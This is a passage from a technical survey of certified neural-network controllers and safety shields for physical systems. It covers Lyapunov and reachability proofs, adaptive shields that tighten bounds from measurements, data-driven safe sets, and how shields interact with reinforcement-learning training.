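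In 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues showed in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* how to train a controller and its Lyapunov function together and verify them with α,β-CROWN. They and others searched for counterexamples with fast gradient methods during training and left the slower formal proof to the end. The paper's formulation also allowed the certified region to touch the edge of the training domain, but someone still had to choose that domain beforehand, and the certified region could not extend beyond it.

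Li and colleagues let the domain grow during training. They rely on a theorem by Zubov about a function W that describes the true region of attraction exactly. W is 0 at the target, below 1 wherever the plant eventually reaches the target, and approaches 1 at the edge of that region. One such function is

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where a and p are positive constants and the integral adds up the plant's distance from the target for all future time. If the plant never reaches the target, the integral is infinite and W is 1.

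Training has two stages. In the first, the program chooses training states inside its current estimate of the region and near the edge, where W is close to 1. From time to time it simulates runs from inside the estimate and enlarges the training domain to include the furthest states that converging runs visit. In the second stage, it searches for violations of the decrease condition and corrects them.

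The choice of training states matters because a region of attraction may fill only a tiny part of the domain. For a cart that balances a pole, a system with four state variables, the final region filled less than 1% of the domain. When Li and colleagues chose training states at random, none of the controllers passed any test. As with the policies in Particle World, good test results did not guarantee a proof. When Li and colleagues left out the second stage, all the simulated runs converged, but the proof always failed.

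The certified regions were much larger than those from earlier methods. In one path-tracking task, the area rose from 24.1 with the method of Yang and colleagues to 122.0. For the cart, the volume was about 330 times that of the best earlier method, which succeeded in only one of five attempts. Verification with α,β-CROWN took about four seconds for each two-variable system, but 21 hours for the cart.

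For systems with more variables, the largest reported gains have not been proved. On a planar quadrotor model with six state variables, Li and colleagues report a region 150,000 times as large as before, which is a factor of only about seven in each dimension. They checked the decrease condition in that region only by searching for counterexamples. In a 12-variable quadrotor model, such searches often found counterexamples, although more than a million simulated runs all reached the target.

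The verifier did prove that the six-variable quadrotor never leaves a smaller region, where V ≤ 0.2. It only had to check a thin layer at the region's edge, but this still took 58 hours. The proof doesn't show whether the quadrotor reaches its target, but it is enough to switch off a shield, provided the region contains no unsafe state.

### Enlarging a region after training

Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarge the certified region without changing the networks. After certifying the training domain, their program checks the decrease condition in a ring around it. The program adds the ring if the check succeeds, and repeats this with the next ring until a check fails. It then recalculates the largest usable limit on V.

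For an inverted pendulum, this increased the average area of the best neural certificate from 132 to 821. For a path-tracking vehicle, the area increased less, from 13.6 to 24.2. A simple quadratic V did better for the vehicle, with its area growing from 12.1 to 55.8, because its decrease condition continued to hold much further out. More flexible functions fit the training domain better, but they can behave unpredictably beyond it.

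The expansion took about two minutes for the pendulum and less than 40 seconds for the vehicle. Both systems have only two state variables, and with more, each ring would contain many more boxes to check. The program stops at the first failed ring, even if the violation affects only one corner, so a version that could expand in only some directions might certify a larger region.

### Disturbances and larger systems

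Most of these proofs assume that the model is exact. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, allow for a disturbance of up to ε(x) that acts on the plant through a matrix G. Their decrease condition is

∇V · f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V · G‖ ε(x) ≤ −ω(x),

where ω is positive away from the target. The extra term is the most that the disturbance can raise V, so V falls even when the disturbance pushes in the worst direction. Close to the target the disturbance may win, so the proof shows only that the plant ends up near the target and stays there.

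Despite this stricter condition, the certified region for an inverted pendulum covered 72 to 75% of the state space, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller and 29% for an earlier neural method. Wei and colleagues obtain tight bounds by limiting how steep and how curved the networks can be, which makes the networks easier to verify but less expressive.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) instead use contraction, as Jäger and colleagues did for the core region of their backup. They train a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables and verify a box of states at once by checking 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corner cases. The table compares the largest systems for which these methods have produced proofs.

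| Work | System | State variables | What the proof shows | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Cart with pole | 4 | V decreases in the whole region | 21 h |
| Li and colleagues | Flat quadrotor | 6 | The plant never leaves a smaller region | 58 h |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-link robot arm | 4 | V decreases in a given box | 53 min |
| Wei and colleagues | Flat quadrotor | 6 | V decreases despite disturbances | 8 min |
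| Wei and colleagues | Industrial robot arm | 8 | V decreases despite disturbances | 9.5 h |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | Neighbouring runs converge in a given region | Under 10 min, with training |

The times show that verification has become faster, but they can't be compared directly because the networks, regions and computers differ, and a small region is easier to verify than a large one. To use either result about a given box or region, engineers would also have to show that the plant stays inside it, for example with the argument about c*.

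Yarbrough and colleagues' result is the most relevant for a controller that already exists, because their program searches only for V and leaves the controller unchanged. The arm's controller had four layers of 64 neurons, and the proof covers joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the target. They also certified an epidemic model with ten state variables in 77 s, but that model has no controller. The other methods in the table train the controller together with its certificate, so the controller they prove safe may not be the high-performance one that the engineers wanted to use without a shield.

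A certified region can also be smaller than the region where the controller works. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proves that a network can hold an iron ball at a set height, and reports that the controller's region of attraction is larger than the region the proof guarantees.

All these certificates need a target state that the plant moves towards. This suits balancing and hovering, as well as path following, where the target is zero deviation from the path. A robot that explores a building has no such target, so its engineers need an invariant region that does not depend on convergence, or a proof that covers only a limited time.

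### Following the closed loop for a limited time

Closed-loop reachability calculates where the plant can go under the learned controller from a set of possible starting states, and it needs no Lyapunov function. In each cycle, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the commands that the network could give anywhere in the current set, then calculates how the plant could move until the next command. The resulting set becomes the start of the next cycle. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the plant is safe for the period the calculation covers.

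Because of the wrapping effect, the sets may eventually include an unsafe state even if the plant would never reach one. The calculation must also keep each state paired with the controller's command for it. If it combines the fastest car in the set with the command meant for the slowest, it will predict collisions that cannot happen.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) uses branch and bound to keep the sets small. Its program, CLIPPER, handled a 12-variable aircraft model and a six-variable attitude controller that the established tool CORA could not. These were among the largest of 12 test problems from a 2025 competition. CLIPPER treats time as a series of separate steps, so its results do not cover what happens between them, unlike those of the method that alternates between commands and motion.

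Finite-time proofs can handle more state variables than the Lyapunov proofs in the table, but they guarantee less, since a proof of safety for five seconds does not rule out a crash in the sixth. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, explains that repeated one-step calculations establish safety over a finite horizon.

If one of the later sets fits entirely inside the starting set, the same proof applies again from there, so the guarantee extends to unlimited time. This kind of proof doesn't require a target, so it would also suit a robot that patrols a fixed route. But the over-approximated set must become at least as small as the starting set, which is difficult if errors accumulate faster than the controller corrects deviations.

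A shield can also use a proof that covers only a finite time. If the reachable sets for the next two seconds contain no unsafe state and the last one lies in the known recoverable region, the shield can stay off for those two seconds, because the backup can still take over at the end. With a 50 ms control cycle, one test of whether the plant is in the starting set would replace 40 checks of individual commands.

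## Can data from operation enlarge the region?

Measurements can correct an overly conservative value in the model, which a better proof cannot do. Suppose they raise the proved lower bound on the car's braking from 4 to 4.8 m/s². The stopping distance from 10 m/s then falls from 12.5 to 10.4 m. At 18 m from the wall, the shield can now allow the acceleration of 2 m/s² that it previously overrode, because after accelerating, the car would need 12.6 m to stop and have 12.75 m left.

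### What "proved" means when a bound is measured

Sensors are noisy, so a measured bound could be wrong. Suppose each measurement of the brakes has a random error with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 m/s², and the average of n measurements is 5 m/s². To get a lower bound, the engineers subtract a margin of zσ/√n from the average, where z depends on how much risk they accept. If they accept a 5% chance that this procedure gives too high a bound, z is about 1.64, and 17 measurements justify a bound of 4.8 m/s². If they accept only one chance in a million, z is about 4.75, and they need 142 measurements for the same bound.

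The car is still certain to stop in time if the brakes deliver at least 4.8 m/s², but it is now only probable that they do. This differs from a small risk on each journey, because a bound that is too high stays too high on every journey until someone corrects it. A shield that calculates 1,000 bounds, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of using at least one wrong bound. Averaging reduces only random errors, so it would not correct a sensor that always reads 0.3 m/s² too high.

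### One proof for every possible bound

If every new bound required a new proof, measurements would be of little use during operation. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, avoid this by doing the proof once, before operation, with letters in place of the uncertain figures. They use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine digital decisions with continuous motion. The formula they prove has the form

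Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

It means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies Init, Safe holds however many times the controller acts and the plant moves on to the next cycle. Ctrl stands for every command the shield would allow, so the proof covers any learned controller.

One of their examples is a train at position x with speed v that must stop before a point e on the track. The controller can command an acceleration u as low as −B, but the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield keeps a lower bound θ_low and an upper bound φ_high. Full braking therefore slows the train by at least θ_low·B − φ_high, and the safe region is

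x + v² / (2(θ_low·B − φ_high)) ≤ e.

This is the stopping rule for the car and the wall, with θB − φ in place of the braking rate. For example, if B is 5 m/s², θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.5 m/s², the guaranteed braking rate is 4 m/s². If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.98 and φ is at most 0.1 m/s², the guaranteed rate rises to 4.8 m/s², and the same proof applies.

Software turns the engineers' specification into a set of proof obligations, which are the formulas they have to prove:

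- Every state in the region is safe.
- Any allowed command, followed by one cycle of motion, leads to another state in the region.
- The shield always allows at least one command.
- Tighter bounds never remove a state from the region.
- Each rule for calculating a bound from data is correct.

Without the fourth obligation, a new measurement could leave the train outside the region, where the shield might have no safe command to issue.

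The team's four case studies produced 32 proof obligations. The theorem prover KeYmaera X could prove 27 of them automatically or with trivial guidance, and an experienced user can prove each of the others in under an hour. During operation, the shield only has to insert the current bounds into a formula and check it. This took 0.4 to 2.4 ms per step on average, including the calculation of new bounds.

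### How the shield tightens its bounds

The rules for calculating bounds have to be as reliable as the proof. Feng and colleagues explain them with a second train, on a track whose slope varies. The slope adds an unknown acceleration f(x) at position x. The engineers know that f never exceeds a limit F and that it changes by at most k per metre. A limit of this kind on how fast a function can change is called a Lipschitz constant. The shield can get an upper bound on f at the train's current position in three ways:

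1. It can use F, which is valid everywhere.
2. It can take an earlier bound from position xᵢ and add k|x − xᵢ|, the most that f can have risen since.
3. It can combine noisy measurements ωᵢ from several positions into the bound Σλᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + σz√(Σλᵢ²), where the weights λᵢ add up to 1.

In the third rule, putting all the weight on the nearest measurement keeps the first term small, but spreading it evenly across measurements reduces the allowance for noise. A separate program, the inference policy, chooses the weights and how much risk to accept. Engineers can use reinforcement learning for this policy without endangering the train, because a poor choice only loosens the bound.

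Each use of the third rule subtracts the accepted risk from a safety budget, which is the highest acceptable probability that the system ever becomes unsafe. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever violating the safety requirement is no higher than the initial budget, provided the real system fits the model. This guarantee still holds after the budget is used up, but the shield can no longer learn from measurements.

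The inference policy must select measurements without access to their values. If each measurement has a 5% chance of being misleadingly favourable, a policy that could take 20 and keep the most favourable would have a 64% chance of a misleading result. The shield also must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. The train's later position depends partly on earlier measured values, so even a policy with access only to the position could end up selecting favourable measurements.

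### What the adaptive shields achieved

Feng and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning in simulation and compared their average reward after training. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | No shield | Shield with fixed bounds | Adaptive shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
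| Train on smooth tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

No agent crashed with either shield. The agents whose shield used fixed bounds also received the bounds calculated from data as inputs, so the gain comes from using those bounds in the shield itself.

The difference was largest for the robot, which had to find a bridge at night with a lamp that works only at close range. With fixed bounds, the shield could never let it cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and move along the bank until it found the bridge.

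In the aircraft task, the other aircraft may or may not follow the rules for avoiding collisions, and the shield has to assume the worst until it has evidence otherwise. Two independent signs indicate that the other aircraft is following the rules, each with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. The risk budget for each episode is one in ten million, so one sign is not enough. Both signs are wrong together only once in 100 million cases, which is within the budget.

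Data from operation did not help when the statistical bound was too loose. On the hilly track, the adaptive shield earned 7.0 when it allowed for noise with Hoeffding's inequality, which relies on the errors being bounded. With Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only their variance, it earned 5.4, about the same as with no data.

How often the measurements were combined also mattered. With a noisy sensor on smooth tracks, combining them every 20 steps earned 8.7, and combining them at every step earned 6.4. With a precise sensor on irregular tracks, frequent updates earned more (9.6 versus 8.5).

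The train crashed more often during training when the safety budget allowed more risk. With a 10% risk allowed per episode on the smooth tracks, it crashed 124 times on average during training. At 0.1%, there was one crash in three training runs, and at 0.001% there were none. The risk also adds up over episodes, so a risk of one in ten million per episode becomes one in a thousand after 10,000 episodes.

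The simulated environments were built to fit the shields' models. The absence of crashes is therefore good evidence that the software works as intended, but weak evidence that engineers could justify a value for k or a noise distribution on a real railway.

### From Gaussian processes to shields for unknown dynamics

This kind of adaptive shield needs equations in which only certain quantities are unknown. When engineers cannot write such equations, they can learn the dynamics from data. For years, a standard tool for this was the Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the dynamics at every state and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty is small near the data and grows with distance from them.

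Berkenkamp and Schoellig used Gaussian processes for safe robot control in 2015. In 2017, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues used them to enlarge a region of attraction by experimenting only inside their current estimate of the region. Fisac and colleagues combined Gaussian processes with reachability analysis in 2019. Feng and colleagues object that the safety guarantees of such methods depend on the kernel, a function chosen in advance that determines how similar the plant's behaviour is assumed to be in two different states. They consider this kind of assumption nearly impossible to check by experiment. It is also harder to discuss with a railway engineer than a limit on how quickly the slope of a railway can change.

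Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, build a complete shield on this kind of model. They use deep kernel learning, in which a neural network processes the inputs of a Gaussian process to make its predictions more accurate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a prediction at state x is at most

s(x)√(B² − γ) + √(½λ(x) ln(2/δ)).

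Here s(x) is the model's uncertainty, γ depends on the data, and λ(x) depends on the data and the size of the disturbances. B limits how complicated the true dynamics can be, as measured by the kernel. The engineers have to supply B, and the bound fails if B is too low.

The method turns these predictions into a shield in four steps:

1. It divides the state space into a finite number of cells.
2. For every cell and action, it calculates a lower and an upper limit on the probability of moving to each other cell. The limits allow for disturbances, prediction errors and the size of the cells.
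3. It starts by allowing every action and calculates the highest probability of a violation that the allowed actions could lead to from each cell.
4. It removes the actions whose risk reaches a set limit, 5% in the tests, and repeats the calculation until there is nothing left to remove.

The learned controller can then choose any remaining action. If no action in a cell meets the limit, the program keeps the least risky one and marks the cell as having no guarantee.

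On a system with two state variables, the shield prevented every violation in a million simulated runs of 1,000 steps. The team then applied the method to a satellite in Basilisk, a simulator approved for flight projects. The satellite could point at the sun, send data, slow its reaction wheels or photograph one of 32 targets. The model had six state variables, including battery charge and wheel speed, and used 125,000 data points for each operating mode.

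The team simulated 1,000 satellites on random low orbits and chose their actions at random. All of them survived with the shield, but without it every satellite failed well before the end of the tenth orbit, usually because it ran out of power.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. It covers only the next two one-minute steps and holds for 59.6% of the cells. When the team required safety for all time, the program found no safe action anywhere. It therefore found no invariant region, so the satellite could still enter a state from which it will later run out of power. Reed and Lahijanian suspect that their six variables leave out too much. For example, the wheel speeds omit the direction of rotation.

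This shield is also built once, from a fixed set of data. Preparing the cells and their probabilities for the satellite took 17 hours, so the method in its present form could not add new measurements during operation.

### Enlarging a region from recorded runs

If the dynamics are linear, a single recording can replace the model. *From Raw Data to Safety* (Bajelani and van Heusden, 2024) uses Willems' fundamental lemma. By this lemma, if the commands in the recording vary enough, every possible run of a linear system up to a certain length is a weighted sum of segments from the recording. Like the small drone's predictive filter, the paper's safety filter searches for commands that lead to a known safe set, but it makes its predictions from the recording.

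At first, the safe set contains only one point, where the system is at rest. If the filter looks only a few steps ahead, it must keep the system close to that point. But any state from which the system can safely return is also safe, so the filter can add the states the system has visited to the set. It can also add every state between them.

The car shows why this works. If it can brake at 5 m/s², it can stop in time from 5 m/s when it is 2.5 m from the wall, and from 10 m/s when it is 10 m away. The state halfway between these is 7.5 m/s at 6.25 m. If the car uses the average of the braking commands for the other two states, it brakes at 5 m/s² for one second and 2.5 m/s² for the next, and stops after exactly 6.25 m. The argument fails if the dynamics are non-linear or if the safe states are not convex, as when a robot is safe on either side of a pillar but not halfway between.

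Bajelani and van Heusden tested the filter on one small simulated system with delayed commands. The original filter, which predicted only six steps ahead, kept the system in a narrow band around its resting point. With the expanding set, the system could use the whole permitted range after about 100 seconds.

The team also enlarged the set without running the system, by adding states from the command sequences the filter had calculated, and reached the same final set. In this setting, then, operation provides no new information about the dynamics, and visiting more states only reveals what already follows from the original recording. That changes when measurements are noisy, a case the method does not yet cover.

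Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, extend the idea to non-linear systems. Their method needs recorded states, commands and rates of change, and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the dynamics can differ between nearby states. Suppose a car's brakes delivered 5 m/s² at a speed of 10 m/s, and this figure can change by at most 0.1 m/s² for each m/s of speed. The brakes must then deliver at least 4.6 m/s² at 14 m/s. The program makes such a worst-case estimate for every recorded command and picks the command with the best one. If the Lipschitz constant is valid and the recorded data are exact, the resulting safe set is guaranteed to lie within the true one, not just with high probability.

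The team simulated the XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to change from hovering to forward flight. They began with a small region that a backup controller could protect and ran one-second experiments from states near its edge. After each batch, they recalculated the region. After 20 rounds and about seven minutes of flight data, the region covered 51.6% of the true safe set, and no experiment had violated the safety limits.

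Each recalculation took around 40 minutes on a graphics processor, although the model has only three state variables. The method would therefore suit a programme of test flights better than adaptation in the air. The team also estimated the Lipschitz constants from earlier flight data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

A single Lipschitz constant must allow for the fastest change anywhere, which makes the region small. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares, 2026) avoids this by making a stronger assumption, that the form of the non-linear terms is known and only their coefficients are unknown. Its conditions can therefore account for how the terms curve in each direction. In simulations, its safe sets were up to 4.1 times as large as those of a method based on Lipschitz constants. The method designs the controller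 together with the set, so it would provide a backup controller rather than certify an existing one.

### When operation reveals new obstacles

A robot in an unfamiliar building may have an accurate model of its own motion but no map of the obstacles. As it maps them during operation, the safety requirement changes. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for this case.

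The robot sees only a square area around itself. On the coarsest grid, this area has 20 × 20 = 400 positions, each of which may contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield in advance for every combination of obstacles would take 2⁴⁰⁰ calculations. Recalculating the shield from scratch after every step is possible but slow.

The team instead prepares one shield for each position, as if it held the only obstacle. During operation, the program selects the shields for the blocked positions and keeps only the commands that all of them allow. This can leave some states with no command, for example when one shield allows only left turns and another only right turns. The program removes these states and works backwards from them, as when computing a winning region, until every remaining state has a safe command. The result is as permissive as a shield computed from scratch on the same grid.

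The robot also has to switch safely from one shield to the next as it moves. Each shield treats everything outside the visible square as an obstacle, so it always leaves the robot a way to stay inside the square. If a newly discovered obstacle prevents the next shield from guaranteeing safety from the robot's current state, the robot keeps using the old shield, which remains valid because the obstacles do not move.

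Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. The team tested them on 70 random navigation problems for each grid. Adapting a shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times as fast as building one from scratch.

This is still too slow for the simulated robot if an adaptation takes seconds, because the robot's control cycle lasts 0.1 s. In principle, the robot could keep using the old shield until the new one is ready, but it would be confined to the old square for longer. The robot also got stuck in some simulations, which is a known problem with shields.

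### Certain or probable, growing or shrinking

The methods differ in what engineers have to know beforehand and in what happens to the region afterwards.

| Work | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Can the region shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Form of the equations, limits on the unknowns, distribution of the noise | Probabilistic, for all time | Not through bounds on constants; bounds on a varying quantity loosen with distance |
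| Reed and Lahijanian | Limit on the complexity of the dynamics, bounded disturbances | Probabilistic; two steps for the satellite | Fixed once built |
| Bajelani and van Heusden | Linear dynamics, data without noise | Certain | No |
| Choi and colleagues | Valid Lipschitz constant, exact data | Certain | New data can only enlarge it |
| Modares and colleagues | Known non-linear terms, bounded disturbances | Certain | Fixed once built |
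| Corsi and colleagues | Known model of the robot, bounded disturbances, stationary obstacles | Certain | Yes, when a new obstacle appears |

"Certain" in the table means only that the argument does not use probability. It does not make a guarantee stronger in practice. A certain guarantee that assumes noise-free data does not apply to any real sensor, while a one-in-a-million risk under a realistic noise model may be acceptable.

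If the region can only grow, an update never leaves the plant outside it. But if one faulty reading adds an unsafe state to Bajelani and van Heusden's set, no later measurement removes it. Their method would also keep states that have become unsafe because the plant has changed. Corsi and colleagues let the region shrink, which is safe only because the old shield still works while the robot looks for a state that the new shield covers.

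### Data from where the system has already been

A shield keeps the plant inside the known region, so most of the data come from there, but enlarging the region requires information about what happens outside it. How far away the data are useful depends on the assumptions about the unknown quantity. Measurements from one place are valid everywhere if the quantity is a constant, but become less informative with distance if it varies. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a bound on the slope's effect loosens by 1 m/s² over 500 m on the irregular tracks, but by only 0.005 m/s² on the smooth ones.

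Data can also be too uniform to show how strongly the train responds to commands. The shield estimates this by dividing the difference between two measured accelerations by the difference between the two commands. If the commands differ by 5 m/s², the division reduces the noise to a fifth, but if they differ by 0.1 m/s², it makes the noise ten times as large. If the controller always gives the same command, the shield cannot estimate the response at all. Bajelani and van Heusden's recording must contain varied commands for a similar reason.

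Choi and colleagues deal with the problem by starting their experiments near the edge of the region, where new data help most, and letting a safety controller take over if the aircraft comes too close to leaving it. Reed and Lahijanian avoid the problem by collecting data in a simulator, where a satellite can run out of power without harm. Operators would keep a real satellite well away from running out of power, so with data from one, the error bounds near that state would be wider and the shield could allow fewer actions there.

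The bias in the data is partly useful because learning from operation, like proof-on-demand, improves the shield most around the states that the learned controller tends to visit. But the rarely visited states matter too, because the safety argument depends on what the backup can do in an emergency. A car that brakes gently every day provides hundreds of measurements of gentle braking, but these justify a bound of 4.8 m/s² on full braking only if the engineers know how gentle and full braking are related. Otherwise they need to test the brakes at full power.

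## How does a shield affect what a controller learns?

Like a shield that learns from operation, a controller that learns behind a shield gets data only on permitted commands, because the plant carries out no others. When the shield overrides a command, the learning algorithm must also credit the reward either to the command the controller proposed or to the one the plant carried out.

Engineers could avoid both problems by training the controller in a simulator without a shield and adding the shield afterwards, but the controller would not learn to account for the shield. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tried this on a small drone in *Safety Filtering While Training*. The drone followed its path poorly because the controller and the shield interacted in unforeseen ways. A controller trained with the shield flew the drone more smoothly and closer to the path.

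### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes three ways to keep training safe. Masking removes unsafe commands from the controller's options, as a pre-shield does. Replacement and projection are post-shields. Replacement substitutes a safe command that need not resemble the proposed one, while projection substitutes the safe command closest to it.

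The car from the earlier examples, at 10 m/s and 18 m from the wall, can safely accelerate at up to about 2.5 m/s². Suppose its commands range from −5 m/s² (full braking) to 3 m/s², and the controller proposes 3. Projection changes this to 2.5. Replacement substitutes either the backup's command, −5, or a random value between −5 and 2.5. With masking, the controller could not have proposed 3.

The methods also change which commands the controller tries. An untrained controller that picks every value in the range equally often proposes an unsafe value about 6% of the time. Projection changes all of these unsafe values to exactly 2.5, the edge of the safe range, so the car uses that value far more often than any other. Random replacement spreads the substituted values over the whole safe range.

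Masking is simple when the controller chooses from a list. If it would brake with a probability of 20%, hold its speed with 30% and accelerate with 50%, and the shield forbids accelerating, the first two probabilities rise to 40% and 60%. A continuous range is harder to mask. Krasowski and colleagues' method squeezes the full range of commands into a safe one, but both ranges must have the same midpoint. The midpoint of the car's full range is −1 m/s², so the largest safe range the method can use is −4.5 to 2.5 m/s². The controller therefore can't use the hardest braking, even though that braking is safe.

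### Which command gets the credit

After each step, a reinforcement learning algorithm records the state, the command, the reward and the next state, and learns from these records. Suppose the controller proposed 3 m/s² and the shield braked instead. The algorithm learns what happens when the controller proposes 3 m/s² behind this shield if the proposal is recorded as the command, but if the braking command is recorded, it learns only what braking does.

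Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the shield's command, because a post-shield otherwise disrupts the link between an action and its reward. Whether this works depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, assume that the recorded commands come from the current policy, but the shield's commands do not. Off-policy algorithms, such as TD3, can learn from commands that another controller chose. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that an off-policy algorithm can even treat the shield as an expert and learn from its corrections.

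Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone in position. They trained five algorithms ten times each and gave every method the same set of safe states. The table shows the average reward (closer to zero is better) and the intervention rate for the drone after training with two of the algorithms.

| The algorithm learns from | PPO, random replacement | PPO, projection | TD3, random replacement | TD3, projection |
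|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed command | −0.39, 23% | −0.31, 47% | −0.19, 12% | −0.25, 26% |
| Proposed command, with a penalty if overridden | −0.28, 10% | −0.33, 44% | −0.21, 13% | −0.22, 26% |
| Executed command | −0.43, 86% | −0.44, 68% | −0.18, 7% | −0.21, 28% |
| Both of the last two | −0.36, 41% | −0.39, 57% | −0.21, 6% | −0.21, 28% |

Learning from the executed command harmed PPO badly. With random replacement, the shield was still overriding 86% of PPO's commands after training. For TD3, which command it learned from made little difference. Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement gave higher reward than projection or masking, and penalties gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions.

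Projection moves the plant to the edge of the safe region, where few safe commands remain for the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row leave the controller almost no choice. This may explain part of projection's high intervention rate. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the software unable to find a safe command.

No shielded controller violated the safety limits. Without a shield, the versions of PPO and TD3 in the table still had violation rates of 94 to 95% after training, and earned rewards of only −0.86 and −0.90. With the shield, they learned a task that they had failed to learn alone. But the shield did not help every algorithm, since a version of PPO that chooses from a list of commands learned to fly without violations by itself and earned −0.11, as much as the best shielded version.

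### When different proposals have the same effect

Projection can also stop a controller from improving. Suppose the car's best command is 1 m/s², but the controller proposes 3 and the shield reduces this to 2.5. If the controller proposed 2.9 or 2.6 instead, the car would still accelerate at 2.5 and receive the same reward. Many learning algorithms make small changes in whichever direction raises the expected reward. Here small changes don't affect the reward, so the controller may never learn to propose 1.

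Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They analyse two ways to build the projection into the training:

- The algorithm can treat the projection as part of the environment. A second network, the critic, then estimates how much reward each proposal will earn. A perfect critic would give the same estimate for every proposal above 2.5, but a real critic's errors may give the controller some direction to follow.
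- The algorithm can treat the projection as part of the policy and calculate how the executed command changes with the proposal. Above 2.5 it does not change at all, so the algorithm always loses this information.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable result is the same for both designs. The individual learning steps are also identical for some algorithms, including A2C, but they differ for TD3.

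The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w · (proposed command − executed command)²,

where w is a weight that the engineers choose. If w is 1, a proposal of 3 m/s² costs 0.25 and a proposal of 2.7 costs only 0.04. The penalty therefore leads the controller back to 2.5, and from there the reward can lead it to 1.

Markgraf and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a drone, steering around obstacles, and heating a building cheaply. They trained each version seven times. Without penalties, TD3 did clearly better in three tasks when the projection was part of the environment, because several runs with the other design never converged. Penalties improved the other design in all four tasks. At least one of its improved versions matched or beat the environment design with penalties, but took 3 to 12 times as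 long to train.

With A2C, penalties helped considerably with the pendulum and the drone but slightly reduced performance in the obstacle task. The pendulum and the drone have to stay near the middle of their safe regions, so keeping away from the edge does not hurt their performance, whereas the shortest route around obstacles runs along the edge.

In theory, the controller could avoid the penalty even there without losing performance, by proposing the command that the shield would substitute. But if it varies its commands at random, some will exceed the limit. If the car's controller aims at the limit of 2.5 m/s² and its commands vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, half of them exceed the limit and the average penalty is 0.125. If it aims at 2 m/s², the average penalty drops to about 0.02. The controller may therefore learn to stay further from the edge than safety requires, which reduces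 both interventions and performance.

### Does a shield limit how good the controller can become?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield does not reduce a learned controller's performance in the long run if it is permissive enough. The paper's perfect filter overrides a command only if the command could take the plant out of the winning region, the largest region in which a controller could keep it safe.

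Let V_safe be the highest long-run reward that any controller can earn without ever endangering the plant, and let V_filter be the highest that any controller can earn behind the filter. The filter never changes the commands of a safe controller, so V_filter ≥ V_safe. Any controller combined with the filter is itself a safe controller, so V_filter ≤ V_safe. The two are therefore equal, so if training gets within ε of the best result behind the filter, the controller and filter together are within ε of the best safe controller.

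The theorem has several conditions:

- The filter is perfect.
- Every training run starts in the winning region.
- The plant, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The same filter stays on after training.

To reach the best result, training must also use a learning algorithm that would converge without a filter. Engineers can rarely prove this convergence for large neural networks. The theorem also does not limit how long training takes.

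Proof-on-demand does not meet these conditions. Its known region is usually smaller than the winning region and grows during operation. The shield may therefore override a command in the first lap and allow it in the fifth, which makes the algorithm's records of that command out of date. Könighofer and colleagues likewise promise convergence only if the shield's corrections stay fixed. Once the region stops growing, the same argument applies, but the controller converges to the best behaviour that this region allows, which may not be the best safe behaviour.

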